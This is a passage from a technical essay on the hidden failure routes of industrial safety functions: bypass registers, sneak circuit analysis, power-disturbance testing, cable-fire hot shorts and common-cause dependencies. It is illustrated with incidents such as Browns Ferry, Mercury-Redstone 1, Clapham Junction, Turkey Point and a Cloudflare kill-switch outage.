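Every method of protecting workers from a safety function also disables it. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, fire broke out in the cable spreading room, where the plant's control cables come together. According to *Fire in the Reactor Building*, the room's carbon dioxide system had no power because people had been working there. Twenty minutes after the fire started, an assistant shift engineer made sure that everyone had left and tried to release the gas from outside, but the system did not respond until he restored the power.

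The gas then failed to put out the fire because the ventilation was still running. Crews kept fighting the fire in that room with portable extinguishers for almost three hours. The ventilation probably mattered more than the delay in restoring power. Disabling the gas while people were in the room was reasonable, but restoring the release circuit did not restore the whole safety function, which also required the ventilation to be off.

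At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the reactor lost the normal supply of water to its steam generators. Three emergency pumps started as designed, but no water got through because a valve in each of the two lines was closed. Operators had closed both valves two days earlier to test the pumps. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator noticed the closed valves and opened them. A maintenance tag had covered one of the two valve indicator lights.

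The presidential commission that investigated the accident could not establish whether the test crew had forgotten to reopen the valves or someone had closed them again later. It judged that the eight minutes without water added to the operators' confusion but did not significantly change the outcome. The serious damage resulted from a relief valve that stuck open and operators who cut back the emergency cooling. Even so, one routine test had closed both lines, so the second line gave no protection.

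Short outages matter most for very reliable functions. If its relays failed independently, the pump's two-relay interlock would fail on one demand in 10,000. Disabling the whole interlock for 53 minutes a year makes it unavailable for one ten-thousandth of the time. If demands are equally likely at any moment, this doubles the chance that the guard will open without stopping the motor.

### Putting it back

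Plants record each temporary disabling of a safety function, called a bypass, in a bypass register. A useful entry includes the function, the physical method, the reason, who approved it and when it expires. The incoming shift reads the register at handover. The register contains only what people wrote down, so critical valves also need supervision, a signal that warns when a valve is out of position. In a 2019 revision of the carbon dioxide standard, NFPA kept the requirement to supervise the lockout unless the local authority waives it.

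The time limit should be based on how much time the function can acceptably be out of service, as in the pump calculation, rather than on how long the job might take. When the limit expires, someone must restore the function or approve a new entry. A bypass that continues without either has become a design change and needs the same review as any other design change.

While a safety function is out of service, something else has to provide protection. If a gas system is locked out but the space still needs protection, the clauses that ORR Protection reproduces require a fire watch, meaning a person with suitable firefighting equipment or the means to restore protection. That person also needs a link to a constantly monitored location. The equipment has to suit the fire. At Browns Ferry, workers emptied three portable extinguishers without effect because air was flowing through the gap where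 the cables burned.

For the gas system, a cautious return to service runs in this order:

1. Clear away tools and check that every part is in place and intact, as OSHA requires before anyone removes a lock.
2. Move people out of the danger area and warn everyone affected.
3. With the control heads still off the cylinders, restore power to the panel and test its outputs, including during a switch from mains to battery.
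4. Reset the panel, confirm that its outputs are dead, refit the control heads and then open the lockout valve.
5. Have someone who did not do the work check each valve and connector by looking at the part itself. A lamp in the control room or a signature on a form is not enough.
6. Test as much of the function as possible without releasing gas, including the ventilation shutdown.
7. Close the register entry, tell the people responsible for fire protection that the system is back, and only then send the fire watch home.

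## Tracing unintended routes in the design

A maintenance crew can isolate only the energy sources it knows about, so engineers need to find unexpected routes during design. One method is sneak circuit analysis, in which an analyst redraws the wiring as simple diagrams, compares them with patterns that have caused trouble before, and asks what could go wrong while every part works properly. NASA's original example, the Redstone rocket that shut down just after lift-off, shows how ordinary checks can miss such a route.

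### The four-inch flight

On 21 November 1960, NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test for the programme that later put the first Americans in space. According to NASA's *MR-1*, the rocket rose four or five inches at most before its engine stopped and it settled back on its fins. The capsule had received the signal that normally marks the end of powered flight, so it began the sequence that follows. The escape tower, a small rocket for pulling the capsule away in an emergency, flew to 4,000 feet without the capsule. The capsule, still on the rocket, then released its parachutes.

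Two days later, George Low of NASA reported the likely cause. A plug in the rocket's tail had two prongs, and one disconnected about half an inch before the other. On this launch, the second prong disconnected 21 milliseconds after the first. The rocket was no longer grounded through its stand, so current ran backwards through the engine-cutoff relay long enough to close it.

Accounts of the hardware differ, but they all describe the same electrical fault. Time's *Lead-Footed Mercury* reported two plugs, one of which pulled out 20 milliseconds after the other, and the diagram in Rankin's handbook also has two cables. Low's version is probably more accurate about the parts because it followed an investigation at the launch site, although NASA still had to confirm the theory at that point by testing another rocket.

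NASA's spokesmen told reporters that this was the first such event in 60 Redstone firings. Low explained that ordinary Redstones were lighter and left the stand faster. The time between the two prongs disconnecting was therefore shorter, presumably too short for the relay to close. Checks before launch could not have revealed the problem, because the relay closed in error only when the rocket was ungrounded.

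NASA then added a ground cable long enough to stay connected until every plug had pulled out, which removed this route. It also changed the rocket's circuits so that no cutoff signal could reach the capsule during the first 130 seconds of thrust (normal cutoff came at 140 seconds). The second change could not keep the engine running, but it protected the capsule against early cutoff signals from any cause, including routes nobody had traced.

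### From wire lists to network trees

The procedure that Boeing's engineers developed for Apollo has six steps:

1. Collect the detailed circuit drawings, the wire lists and the operating manuals.
2. Divide the system into parts small enough to study.
3. Redraw each part as a network tree, with power at the top and ground at the bottom.
4. Match each junction in the tree to a standard pattern.
5. Put a list of questions, called clues, to each pattern in every operating mode.
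6. Check each suspected sneak against the latest drawings, then report its effect and a proposed correction.

A wire list gives the plug and pin at both ends of every wire. Analysts need this detail because summary diagrams are drawn to explain how a system should work. Rankin warns that these diagrams may omit wires or replace real circuits with simplified equivalents, and either can hide a sneak circuit. Even perfect drawings would not show the stray wire that a repair added to the pump.

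A network tree keeps the power sources, switches, diodes, loads, grounds and labels but leaves out part numbers and physical locations, so a circuit spread over many pages can fit on one sheet. The analyst begins with every switch closed in all its positions, so that the tree contains every conceivable current path. The analyst later opens switches to rule out combinations that cannot occur, such as a two-way switch being in both positions at once.

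Any plug that separates during normal operation counts as a switch. Under this rule, an analyst would have treated the Redstone's tail plug as two switches that open at different moments. Analysts should therefore hesitate to rule out a combination of switch positions just because it lasts a few milliseconds.

Relays need extra care because a relay's coil may be in one tree and its contacts in another. The analyst marks the link between the trees and checks what happens if one relay switches before another. Any later wiring change can invalidate the result, so the analyst needs to know about every design change.

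### Patterns and clues

Four of the five standard patterns look roughly like letters: a Y for the power dome, an upside-down Y for the ground dome, an X for the combination dome and an H. The table gives a typical question for each of the five.

| Pattern | Shape | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | One source, load and return, with no junction | Does the switch's label name what it controls? |
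| Power dome | Two or more sources meet at a junction above a common return | Can a 28-volt supply push current into a 14-volt one? |
| Ground dome | One source divides among two or more returns | Can the ground points be at different voltages? |
| Combination dome | Several sources and returns meet at one junction | Can switching tie two supplies or two returns together? |
| H pattern | A crossbar joins two lines that each run from power to ground | Can current in the crossbar reverse? |

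NASA attributes almost half of all critical sneak circuits to the H pattern, and its clue list for that pattern has more than 60 questions. The H pattern has more sources, returns, loads and switches than the other patterns, so there are more unintended paths that current can take.

The questions on the clue list came from experience. For example, Boeing's team noticed that unusual switch settings connecting two power sources often led to a sneak circuit, and added that to the list. The list is therefore efficient for familiar kinds of circuit, but it may be of little help with a new kind.

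Analysts sort what they find into four types:

- A sneak path lets current or other energy flow along an unexpected route.
- Sneak timing starts, stops or blocks a function at an unexpected moment. The Redstone failure combined bad timing with a sneak path.
- A sneak indication is a false or ambiguous display. In one of Rankin's examples, a lamp lights when either of two valves closes, so it can't confirm that both have closed.
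- A sneak label misleads an operator into using the wrong control. A circuit breaker marked "heaters" may also feed the indicator lights, for instance.

A false display or label can be as dangerous as a stray current. If a sneak path lights an abort lamp, the crew may abort a normal flight.

ECSS's *Sneak analysis* (1997), a European space standard, defines sneak timing more broadly, to include signals that follow their intended route at the wrong time. The stray pulses in the Idaho fire panel would fit that definition, because they reached the latch through its normal input pins.

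### A cargo door that lowers the landing gear

*Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man* (Miller, 1989), a guide for the US Air Force, includes a small H-pattern circuit. An aircraft's cargo door should normally open only when the landing gear is down. A gear-down switch therefore feeds both the mechanism that lowers the gear and a normal door switch, which feeds the door opener. An emergency door switch connects the door opener directly to the power supply so the crew can open the door when the gear is up.

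The gear line and the door line form the uprights of the H, and the normal door switch is the crossbar. Current should flow through the switch only from the gear line to the door line, but the switch conducts in both directions when closed.

Three switches have eight combinations:

| Gear-down switch | Normal door switch | Emergency door switch | Gear mechanism | Door opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
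| Open | Open | Open | Off | Off |
| Closed | Open | Open | On | Off |
| Open | Closed | Open | Off | Off |
| Closed | Closed | Open | On | On |
| Open | Open | Closed | Off | On |
| Closed | Open | Closed | On | On |
| Open | Closed | Closed | On, by the sneak path | On |
| Closed | Closed | Closed | On | On |

If G, N and E stand for the gear-down, normal and emergency switches being closed, the circuit obeys two rules:

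Gear mechanism on = G or (E and N)

Door opener on = E or (G and N)

The designer wanted the gear mechanism to depend on G alone. The extra term, E and N, is the sneak.

It would be easy to trigger in flight. Suppose a crew member closes the normal door switch and nothing happens, because the gear-down switch is open. He leaves the normal switch closed and tries the emergency switch. The door opens, but current also runs from the emergency switch backwards through the normal switch and lowers the landing gear. No part has failed, and testing each door switch by itself would have found nothing wrong.

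Miller's remedy is a diode in series with the normal door switch, so that current can pass from the gear line to the door but not back. The gear mechanism then depends on G alone, and the rule for the door is unchanged. However, if the diode short-circuits, the sneak path returns without any sign, so later tests should include the one dangerous combination of switches.

Naval Sea Systems Command's *Contracting and Management Guide for Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA)* uses a milder version of the same fault, found in some cars, as its example. If the driver presses the brake with the ignition off, the radio switched on and the hazard lights flashing, the radio plays in time with the flashes. The hazard flasher draws power even when the ignition is off, and the brake switch lets that power flow back into the line that feeds the radio.

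On the Redstone, the crossbar was the coil of the cutoff relay, and the reversed current came from the engine's other relay coil.

### Designing sneaks out

Miller recommends avoiding these patterns, which costs far less than finding them later. His most general rule is to give each load one power source and one return. Where a load needs two supplies, diodes or relays should keep the supplies apart.

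Another rule is to keep switches and fuses out of the ground side of a circuit. In a hypothetical circuit, a 100-ohm load on a +15-volt supply and a 900-ohm load on a −15-volt supply return to ground through the same fuse. If that fuse blows first, the two loads are left in series across 30 volts. The 100-ohm load then gets 3 volts and the 900-ohm load gets 27, nearly twice the voltage it was built for.

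Connectors cause the same trouble, because equipment often needs a plug in its ground connection. Miller recommends running a piece of equipment's power and ground through the same connector and branching them in the same way. Otherwise, when a technician pulls a live chassis out of its rack, current can flow backwards through one of the loads and out along the cable's metal shield. In an extreme case, the shield can overheat and start a fire.

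### What the searches found, and what they cost

The Apollo search found many drawing errors as well as sneak circuits. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993) reports that a later analysis of Skylab, the first American space station, found 44 sneak circuits and a number of unnecessary parts. The counts from the two programmes show that sneak circuits were common in carefully engineered spacecraft, but they do not measure how good the method is, because nobody knows how many the analysts missed. Naval Sea Systems Command concedes that it is virtually impossible to tell whether an analysis has found nearly all of them.

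The Navy's guide also gives prices for the analysis in 1979 dollars, based on earlier contracts. The work cost about $29 for each resistor or capacitor, $79 for each relay, transistor or switch, and up to $468 for a large integrated circuit. Analyzing a sample system of 1,000 parts came to $103,800, half of it for the 150 most complex chips. For systems with fewer than about 300 parts, the price was roughly $30,000, give or take $20,000, regardless of size. None of the contracts was competitively bid, so the figures may be a poor guide to what the work had to cost.

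Because of this expense, NASA advises reserving the method for high-hazard areas. Naval Sea Systems Command is less restrictive, arguing that cost alone is a weak objection when a customer can limit the analysis to a few critical subsystems. In practice, the two positions are similar. For a shutdown system, the obvious place to start is the wiring that can drive or release the final elements, and its power supplies.

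ECSS's procedure makes such a limited search easier. The analyst first picks the targets, which are items whose unwanted operation or blocking could cause harm, then finds the sources of energy or data and traces the paths between sources and targets. One standard question is whether a target can be off while its source is on. Another is whether a temporary current path can exist while a switch is changing position, which is almost exactly what happened in the Redstone failure.

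The Navy's guide recommends an analysis when operational malfunctions would be intolerable, when several contractors built equipment that must work together, or when nobody could correct a fault after deployment. It also suggests analyzing an existing system that has unexplained intermittent faults, once engineers have ruled out causes such as temperature and electrical interference. For a new design, NASA prefers to start before the critical design review, the last major check before production. Starting much earlier wastes effort on drawings that will change, while starting later makes corrections more expensive.

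### Other analyses start from different questions

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part and asks what would happen if each part failed. Fault tree analysis begins with an accident and works back through the combinations of faults and errors that could produce it. For the cargo door circuit, the methods lead to different questions:

| Method | Starting point | Question about the aircraft |
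|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A failed part | What happens if the gear-down switch sticks closed? |
| Fault tree | An unwanted event | What could lower the gear in flight? |
| Sneak circuit analysis | The connections between working parts | Can current reach the gear by another route? |
| Functional test | A wanted action | Does the door open on the ground when it should? |

An ordinary FMEA does not list the landing gear sneak circuit, because it can occur without any part failing. An analyst might find it by chance while considering a normal door switch stuck closed, but only by tracing current backwards through that switch with the emergency switch also closed.

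A fault tree is more likely to reveal the route, because it starts from the harmful event and can include operators' actions. But the analyst has to know that the door circuit can power the landing gear before adding that branch. Naval Sea Systems Command points out that fault trees are fairly cheap to prepare after a sneak analysis, because the network trees already contain the routes.

Testing can also miss a dangerous combination of inputs. Most tests confirm that the right inputs produce the right result, and repeating them does not help if they leave that combination out. Testers can use an analysis to identify which combinations to add.

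Sneak circuit analysis assumes that parts work normally, so it would not look for the chafed cable in the pump example. It can also miss effects that the drawings don't show. Naval Sea Systems Command gives the example of an amplifier that oscillates because of stray capacitance, a small unintended electrical coupling between parts.

The method would probably have failed on the Idaho fire panel too. The discharge depended on how a microprocessor behaved at 3 volts, well below its specified range, and a search for suspicious wiring patterns would not cover that. But a network tree that included both the program and the hardware might have exposed the weakness of the software inhibit. The analyst could have seen that the disable setting came before the latch and left everything after it connected. A worst-case analysis, which examines how parts behave at the limits of voltage, temperature and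 ageing, would have been a better way to look for the trigger.

### Software, pipes and data

By 1980, contractors were applying the same approach to computer programs. They treated a program's flow diagram as a circuit and looked for patterns associated with earlier faults, such as loops that never finish and code that can never run. The analysis cost about $10 per assembly-language instruction. Naval Sea Systems Command already expected good coding practice, better compilers and independent checking to reduce the need for it.

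ECSS later advised against sneak analysis of pure software where a project already requires inspections and both static and dynamic analysis. That seems right, since those methods already check much of what sneak analysis would. The case for sneak analysis is stronger where software controls hardware, because a command that the program has blocked may still reach the actuator by another route.

ECSS's definition of a sneak circuit also covers unexpected flows of mass, energy, data or logic. *Sneak analysis applied to process systems* (Whetton, 1992) adapts the method to chemical and other process plants by first modelling the plant as an electrical circuit. In such a model, pressure can stand for voltage, a valve for a switch and a non-return valve for a diode. For example, if a flushing pipe joins a water main to a chemical line and the pressure in the main drops while the flushing valve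 is open, the chemical can flow back into the water, just as current flowed backwards through the door switch. The gas that reaches a warning horn through a branch without a lockout valve also takes an unintended route.

### Automation and slow adoption

Boeing automated the path tracing for Apollo with a program that followed circuits from one drawing to the next. In 1974, Rankin and Williams described building the trees from manufacturing data. A later program from Public Domain Aeronautical Software takes a wire list, assumes switches are closed, and lists paths that meet the criteria for a sneak. An engineer then removes the paths that no real switch setting could produce and works out what the others would do.

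A computer can also easily check the combinations of switch positions in a small circuit. Three switches have 8 combinations, and 20 have about a million. But a program can flag a powered landing gear as wrong only if someone has specified when the gear should have power. ECSS's procedure includes a table for this, which lists the expected state of each input and output in every planned operating mode. Writing that table requires knowing what the system is for, which a wire list does not show.

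Despite these aids, safety engineers have not widely adopted the method, according to *Sneak Path Analysis* (Gregory, 2017). Gregory considered this unfortunate because he thought no other technique could replace its explicit search for systematic design flaws. Older guides suggest several reasons. Miller wrote that the method was known as a "black art" for specialists, and that contractors kept many of their clue lists and programs secret. Customers also had no government-approved procedure to judge the work by. Naval Sea Systems Command therefore advised them to insist on seeing worksheets and network trees, since a list of problems could not show which circuits the contractor had examined.

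Gregory attached a revised procedure to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which many safety engineers already use. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow. When applying "reverse", the team already asks whether a flow can run backwards, which is the most important question in an H pattern, so the two methods fit together well. Gregory reported that his version was repeatable, efficient and suitable for a range of technologies, though he was assessing his own method.

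## Testing the installed system for unintended action

Tests on the installed equipment can reveal what an analysis of the drawings misses, such as the pump's stray wire or the Idaho panel's behaviour at low voltage. Most routine tests check that a safety function acts on demand. For a function that should be off, engineers need to disturb the power supply and check that nothing happens.

### Disturbing the power

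The crew first makes the actuator harmless but keeps it electrically connected. For a gas system, that means taking the control heads off the cylinders and leaving them wired to the panel. The crew then disables the function in the usual way and works through this sequence:

1. Cut the mains abruptly, with a healthy standby battery connected, and wait for the battery to take over.
2. Restore the mains. Repeat with an interruption of a second or less, so that power returns while the voltages inside are still falling.
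3. Lower the mains voltage slowly to zero and raise it again, pausing just above and just below the point where the equipment switches to its battery.
4. Repeat the first three steps with the battery disconnected, and again with a worn-out battery.
5. Switch between every pair of sources the site uses, such as mains, battery and generator, in both directions.
6. Repeat everything with the equipment as warm as it will ever get in service.

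An abrupt power cut was enough to fire the Idaho panel, but a slow drop in voltage can expose different faults. Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Identification of the Specific Mechanism by which the CO2 System in Building* (1999) reports that the panel was designed to switch to its battery when the mains fell to about 100 volts, or 85 per cent of normal. A supply that stayed just above that level would never trigger the switch, so testers need to know that the logic still works there. With no battery, a slow drop may also keep a processor below its working range for longer than an abrupt cut would. Stray pulses then have more time to coincide, although the output line may by then be too weak to fire anything. The combined effect is hard to predict, which is a good reason to run the test.

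Restoring power deserves as much attention as cutting it. On 5 May 1994, staff at the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida were restoring power to safety logic cabinets before a test when this produced a false signal for safety injection, the emergency pumping of cooling water into the reactor (NRC, 1994).

Testers should monitor the actuator rather than the panel's log, which recorded nothing in Idaho. They need a recorder at the actuator's terminals, because a hand-held meter can easily miss a pulse that lasts an eighth of a second. The Idaho engineers used two power recorders and an oscilloscope. They could not synchronize the three clocks exactly, so they lined up the power recorders' traces by the moment mains power was lost.

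Recording the supply voltages inside the equipment also helps. The Idaho outputs fired only occasionally, but the 5-volt line typically collapsed when engineers cut the mains to a panel in a vulnerable arrangement. A recorder on that line could have exposed the problem in the first test, while watching only the outputs might have taken dozens of tests. This works only if the testers know which voltage matters, so they still need the count of clean tests.

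### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose each power cut has a probability p of firing the actuator, and the cuts are independent. The probability that n cuts all pass without a firing is:

P(no firing in n cuts) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a dangerous panel fails on about 3 per cent of cuts, the rough rate in the Idaho tests, a crew that tests it with ten cuts has a 74 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰) of seeing no failures and approving it.

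To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one firing, the crew needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.03 this comes to 98.4, so the crew needs 99 tests. The number rises quickly for rarer faults.

| Chance of firing per power cut | Chance that ten tests are all clean | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a firing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
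| 3% | 74% | 99 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a run of clean tests. If the rate were above about 0.5 per cent, 600 tests would produce at least one firing more than 95 per cent of the time. A tester who sees none can therefore put an upper limit of about 0.5 per cent on the rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For n clean tests, this limit is approximately 3/n. The approximation is too crude for small samples, but the exact limit after ten clean tests is still high, at 26 per cent.

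In Idaho, the protected arrangement did not fire in more than 600 power cuts. If its true firing rate were 3 per cent, the chance of that result would be less than one in 80 million, so the arrangement clearly made a difference. But an upper limit of 0.5 per cent on the rate still allows one discharge in every 200 power cuts. Because the gas can kill everyone in the room, 600 tests without a discharge would not justify leaving the control heads on the cylinders while people work.

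All these figures assume independent trials at a constant rate, which real tests can easily violate. Suppose a panel fires on 6 per cent of power cuts on warm days and never on cool ones, and half of all days are warm. The average rate is 3 per cent. If a crew spreads 99 tests over many randomly chosen days, it has the expected 95 per cent chance of catching the fault. If it runs all 99 on one day, the chance falls to about 50 per cent, because half of all days are cool. More tests on the same day would hardly help. Varying the temperature, the battery and the individual panel improves the chance of detection more than repeating a test under the same convenient conditions.

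### The old wire at Clapham Junction

Power cycling a laboratory copy cannot reveal a wire that exists only in the installed system. Such a wire caused a railway accident near Clapham Junction station in London on 12 December 1988, when a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one and then struck a third. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured.

The signal circuit at Clapham Junction was de-energise to trip, so a relay beside the signal needed current for the signal to show anything but red. When a train occupied the track ahead, a contact in the relay's feed opened, which normally de-energised the relay and turned the signal red. On the morning of the accident, the relay stayed energised. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) traced the current to an old wire that a technician should have removed two weeks earlier.

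On 27 November the technician fitted a new wire in the signal box's relay room. He took one end of the old wire off its terminal but left it bare, at full length and not tied back. He left the other end connected to a fuse, underneath the new wire. This did no harm until 11 December, when he replaced the neighbouring relay and disturbed the wiring. The bare end moved back against its old terminal, so current could bypass the contact that a train would open.

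After the collision, engineers measured 43.5 volts on the relay's coil, even though three trains were standing on the track and should have caused the voltage to be cut off. They traced the cables back to the relay room, where they found two wires on the fuse although the diagram showed one. Each time a supervisor pushed the loose end off its terminal, the voltage going out to the signal disappeared.

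A simple wire count, in which someone counts the wires on each terminal and compares the number with the diagram, would have found the wire on the day of the work. The railway's written instructions required a person other than the installer to do this before the circuit returned to service. Neither the supervisor, the testing and commissioning engineer, nor anyone else did it. Hidden concluded that a proper independent count would have prevented the accident.

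A functional test on 27 November would probably have passed, since the loose end was not yet touching anything. The wire count can find an extra wire while it is still harmless. By the morning of 12 December, anyone who simulated a train and watched the signal would have seen the fault, but no testing engineer had to attend because the job on 11 December counted as a "like for like" replacement. Both checks are therefore necessary, and the functional test needs to include neighbouring circuits that the work may have disturbed.

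The count must be independent because an installer who checks his own work may see what he meant to do rather than what he did. The technician at Clapham Junction had a good reputation, yet for 16 years he had left old wires at full length and pushed them aside without being corrected. Hidden found the same habits throughout his department. Leaving the wire connected at the fuse and bare at its other end was out of character, however, and Hidden attributed both errors to an interruption and probably to the effect of working seven days a week. Even a count by the technician himself would have been better than none, because it would have taken him back to the fuse, and he had hours to spare before testing could begin.

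On the morning of the accident, an engineer had the bare end of the wire cut off for safety, so investigators could not examine it for traces of insulating tape. Testers who find an unexpected wire should photograph it and measure its voltage before they make it safe.

### Live voltage from a burning cable

A fire can create a new actuation path after the installation has passed every test. A control cable often holds live and de-energised conductors side by side. If heat destroys the insulation, a live conductor can touch one that leads to an idle valve or relay and energise it. Engineers call this a hot short. As with the pump's chafed cable, unplugging the wire at the panel does not prevent it.

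Taylor, Melly and colleagues (2013) count three major US programmes of cable-fire tests in about ten years. Two industry bodies, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), jointly ran the first, which was published in 2002. The second was the NRC's CAROLFIRE project, for which *Test Descriptions and Analysis of Circuit Response Data* (Nowlen and Wyant, 2008) describes 78 small-scale tests and a further series. The third, DESIREE-Fire, tested direct-current circuits, which raise a separate problem because plant batteries often have neither pole connected to ground. One damaged conductor can then touch ground without blowing a fuse, so the circuit is still live when a second fault occurs.

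How often a fire actuates a device depends on two probabilities, which EPRI asked an expert panel to estimate separately:

P(spurious actuation) = P(cable damage) × P(spurious actuation given cable damage)

US fire-risk guidance from 2005 put the probability of a spurious actuation, given cable damage, at about 0.6 for conductors within one cable with heat-resistant thermoset insulation. If a fire had an even chance of damaging such a cable, the chance of a spurious actuation would be about 0.3. A hot short is therefore a likely result of cable damage in some circuits.

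The 2005 guidance halved its figure if a small control transformer fed the circuit, because the transformer's voltage might collapse before the device could operate. EPRI's experts had supported this reduction based on tests of only one circuit arrangement and one size of transformer. CAROLFIRE tested larger transformers, and NRC (2007) reported no apparent effect on spurious actuations. The higher figure is safer unless tests on a similar circuit support the reduction.

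Hot shorts were brief in these tests, lasting at most 11.3 minutes in the industry programme and 7.6 minutes in CAROLFIRE. NRC explains that once a cable starts to degrade, it goes through all its failure modes in a fairly short time. A live conductor that has touched its neighbour often then touches ground and blows its fuse. But a different cable or a slower fire could produce longer hot shorts than those observed.

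NRC's *The CAROLFIRE Project* points out that the duration of a hot short can be decisive for "fail-safe" devices. A valve with a spring that closes it on loss of power will reopen during a hot short and close again when the short ends. A motor-driven valve has no spring, so it stays wherever the short left it. A hot short lasting a fraction of a second is enough to actuate a gas cylinder's control head.

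How long a hot short lasts also affects whether two devices will operate at the same time. Suppose a fire causes two hot shorts, each lasting five minutes and starting at a random moment within the same hour. The chance that they overlap is 1 − (55/60)², or about 16 per cent. But if both conductors run through the same tray, the fire will damage them at nearly the same time, and overlap is much more likely.

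Engineers from the NRC and EPRI then tried to turn the test results into figures for risk studies. One panel used the fire tests to rank the conditions that influence hot shorts and, according to the NRC, to identify vulnerable circuit arrangements. A second panel of ten members, five sponsored by each organization, estimated how likely a spurious operation is once a cable is damaged and how long it would last. The NRC's *Joint Assessment of Cable Damage and Quantification of Effects from Fire (JACQUE-FIRE)* (NUREG/CR-7150) presents these estimates as probability distributions for different kinds of control circuit. Distributions show the uncertainty better than single figures would, because the tests covered only some of the circuits found in plants.

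Engineers can list the live conductors that share a cable with each actuator's wire and work out what would happen if each one touched that wire. This analysis takes the place of a fire test, which cannot be done on a plant's installed cables. If the result of contact would be unacceptable, engineers can give the actuator its own cable or, for maintenance, disconnect the wire at the actuator's end.

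### When a test leaves something behind

Testing can itself add hidden actuation paths. In August 2017 a passenger train leaving London Waterloo station hit a stationary engineering train because a set of points, the movable rails that steer a train, was in the wrong position. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, attributes this to uncontrolled wiring in the signalling system. Someone had added the wiring to solve a problem during testing, and it was still there when trains ran again.

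The project used a test desk to simulate points and other equipment. Slides titled *Collision at London Waterloo* report that 664 wires connected the desk to the working railway. These wires did not appear on the sheets that testers used for the wire count, so terminals had more wires than the sheets showed. Nobody logged the discrepancy, which suggests that the testers were leaving the desk's wires out of the count. Once they had a reason to ignore extra wires, the count could no longer reveal a dangerous one. RAIB feared that the railway was forgetting the lessons of Clapham Junction. Temporary test wiring needs its own drawing and count, and someone has to confirm its removal.

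### A self-test that blocked the real signal

A permanent test feature caused the harm at Turkey Point. The plant's two reactors had four load sequencers, controllers that start emergency pumps and fans in a set order to avoid overloading the power supply. Each sequencer tested itself continuously and blocked its own outputs during each test. A real emergency signal was supposed to end the test and unblock the outputs.

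On 3 November 1994, during a test of Unit 4's safety systems, one of Unit 3's sequencers received a safety injection signal and did not start its pump. NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic Places Both Units Outside* (1995) contains the plant owner's explanation. If a real signal arrived 15 seconds or more into certain tests, it ended the test but kept the inhibit latched, which blocked the equipment the signal should have started.

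The self-test cycled through 16 steps of about an hour each, and five of them had this defect. A sequencer could miss a signal from its own reactor during four of the steps, or 25 per cent of the time, and a signal from the other reactor during one. All four sequencers had run the same software since late 1991. The two sequencers serving one reactor would both miss its signal about 6 per cent of the time if their cycles ran independently, and 25 per cent of the time if the cycles coincided.

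The defect affected only emergencies in which the plant still had outside power, and operators could start the pumps by hand. The owner timed six crews doing this on a simulator. With outside power available, the slowest crew took 3 minutes 15 seconds to start everything, only 45 seconds less than the 4 minutes allowed in the analysis of the worst accident. The crews did these exercises within two days of the defect's discovery and may have been unusually alert. In ordinary training that summer, crews had needed 4 to 5 minutes to line up all the equipment, although starting the injection pumps was only part of that work.

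Both the software's designer and its independent verifier overlooked how the inhibits interacted with the test logic. The validation tests did not reveal the problem either, because nobody had sent real signals during every step of the self-test. NRC inspectors called the inadequate review and testing an apparent violation. They also criticized the plant's response to an earlier warning about a similar problem elsewhere as "narrow in scope". A test mode therefore needs its own test, with a real demand sent during every step and at several delays.

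Repeating a test may not reveal a timing fault. Reviewers who later studied the logic of the same software found that the containment spray pumps might not start automatically if a pressure signal arrived within a particular 60-millisecond window. The owner assumed that the signal could come at any time within two minutes, which makes the chance of hitting the window 0.06/120, or one in 2,000. A tester choosing moments at random would need about 6,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

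### A kill switch that caused an outage

Switching something off can also run code that nobody has tried before. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the change. Engineers did not need the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a software command for quickly disabling a rule.

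Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a further set of rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The software correctly skipped the rule, but a later piece of code tried to read the results of the skipped rules, which did not exist, and stopped with an error. Affected websites, which accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare served, returned error pages for about 25 minutes.

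The faulty code had gone unnoticed for many years, and the engineers had followed the standard procedure. Earlier successes with the kill switch gave little assurance because none of them had exercised this path, so they do not count as trials of it in the sample-size calculation.

The speed of the kill switch made the error worse. Cloudflare released the main firewall change gradually, but the kill switch used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Cloudflare has since promised gradual release and health checks for this kind of data too. Gradual release would have suited the shutdown of the test tool, which did not affect customers and could have waited. In a real emergency, though, a stop command that takes hours to spread may arrive too late. Engineers can keep the fast command if they first test it on a few servers for every type of rule it might have to disable.

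## Finding and removing causes shared by redundant channels

Testing one channel gives little evidence about whether a second would fail at the same time. To judge that, engineers list everything each channel depends on, compare the lists, and work out how each shared item could affect both. A shared item may be equipment, such as a compressor, or a practice, such as always sending the same technician to both channels.

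### A dependency table

The work goes in this order:

1. Write down each channel's parts, from sensor to actuator.
2. List what each channel needs or is exposed to: power, cooling, compressed air, clock, network, software, input data, location, maintenance crew and test schedule.
3. Trace each item back to its origin, since two supplies with different names may come from one transformer.
4. Mark every item that the channels share. Include separate items that are alike, such as two valves of the same model.
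5. For each shared item, name the possible root causes and the coupling factor that exposes both channels to them.
6. Work out what each channel does if the item disappears, gets worse gradually or gives a wrong value.

Suppose a gas-fired boiler has a trip system that cuts off the gas when steam pressure gets too high. The system has two channels, each with its own pressure transmitter, logic unit and gas valve. Compressed air holds each valve open, and a spring closes it when that channel's logic unit vents the air. The valves are in series, so closing either one stops the gas.

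A block diagram of this system shows two unconnected rows of three boxes, but the piping drawing shows that both transmitters measure the pressure through one narrow pipe from the boiler, called a tapping.

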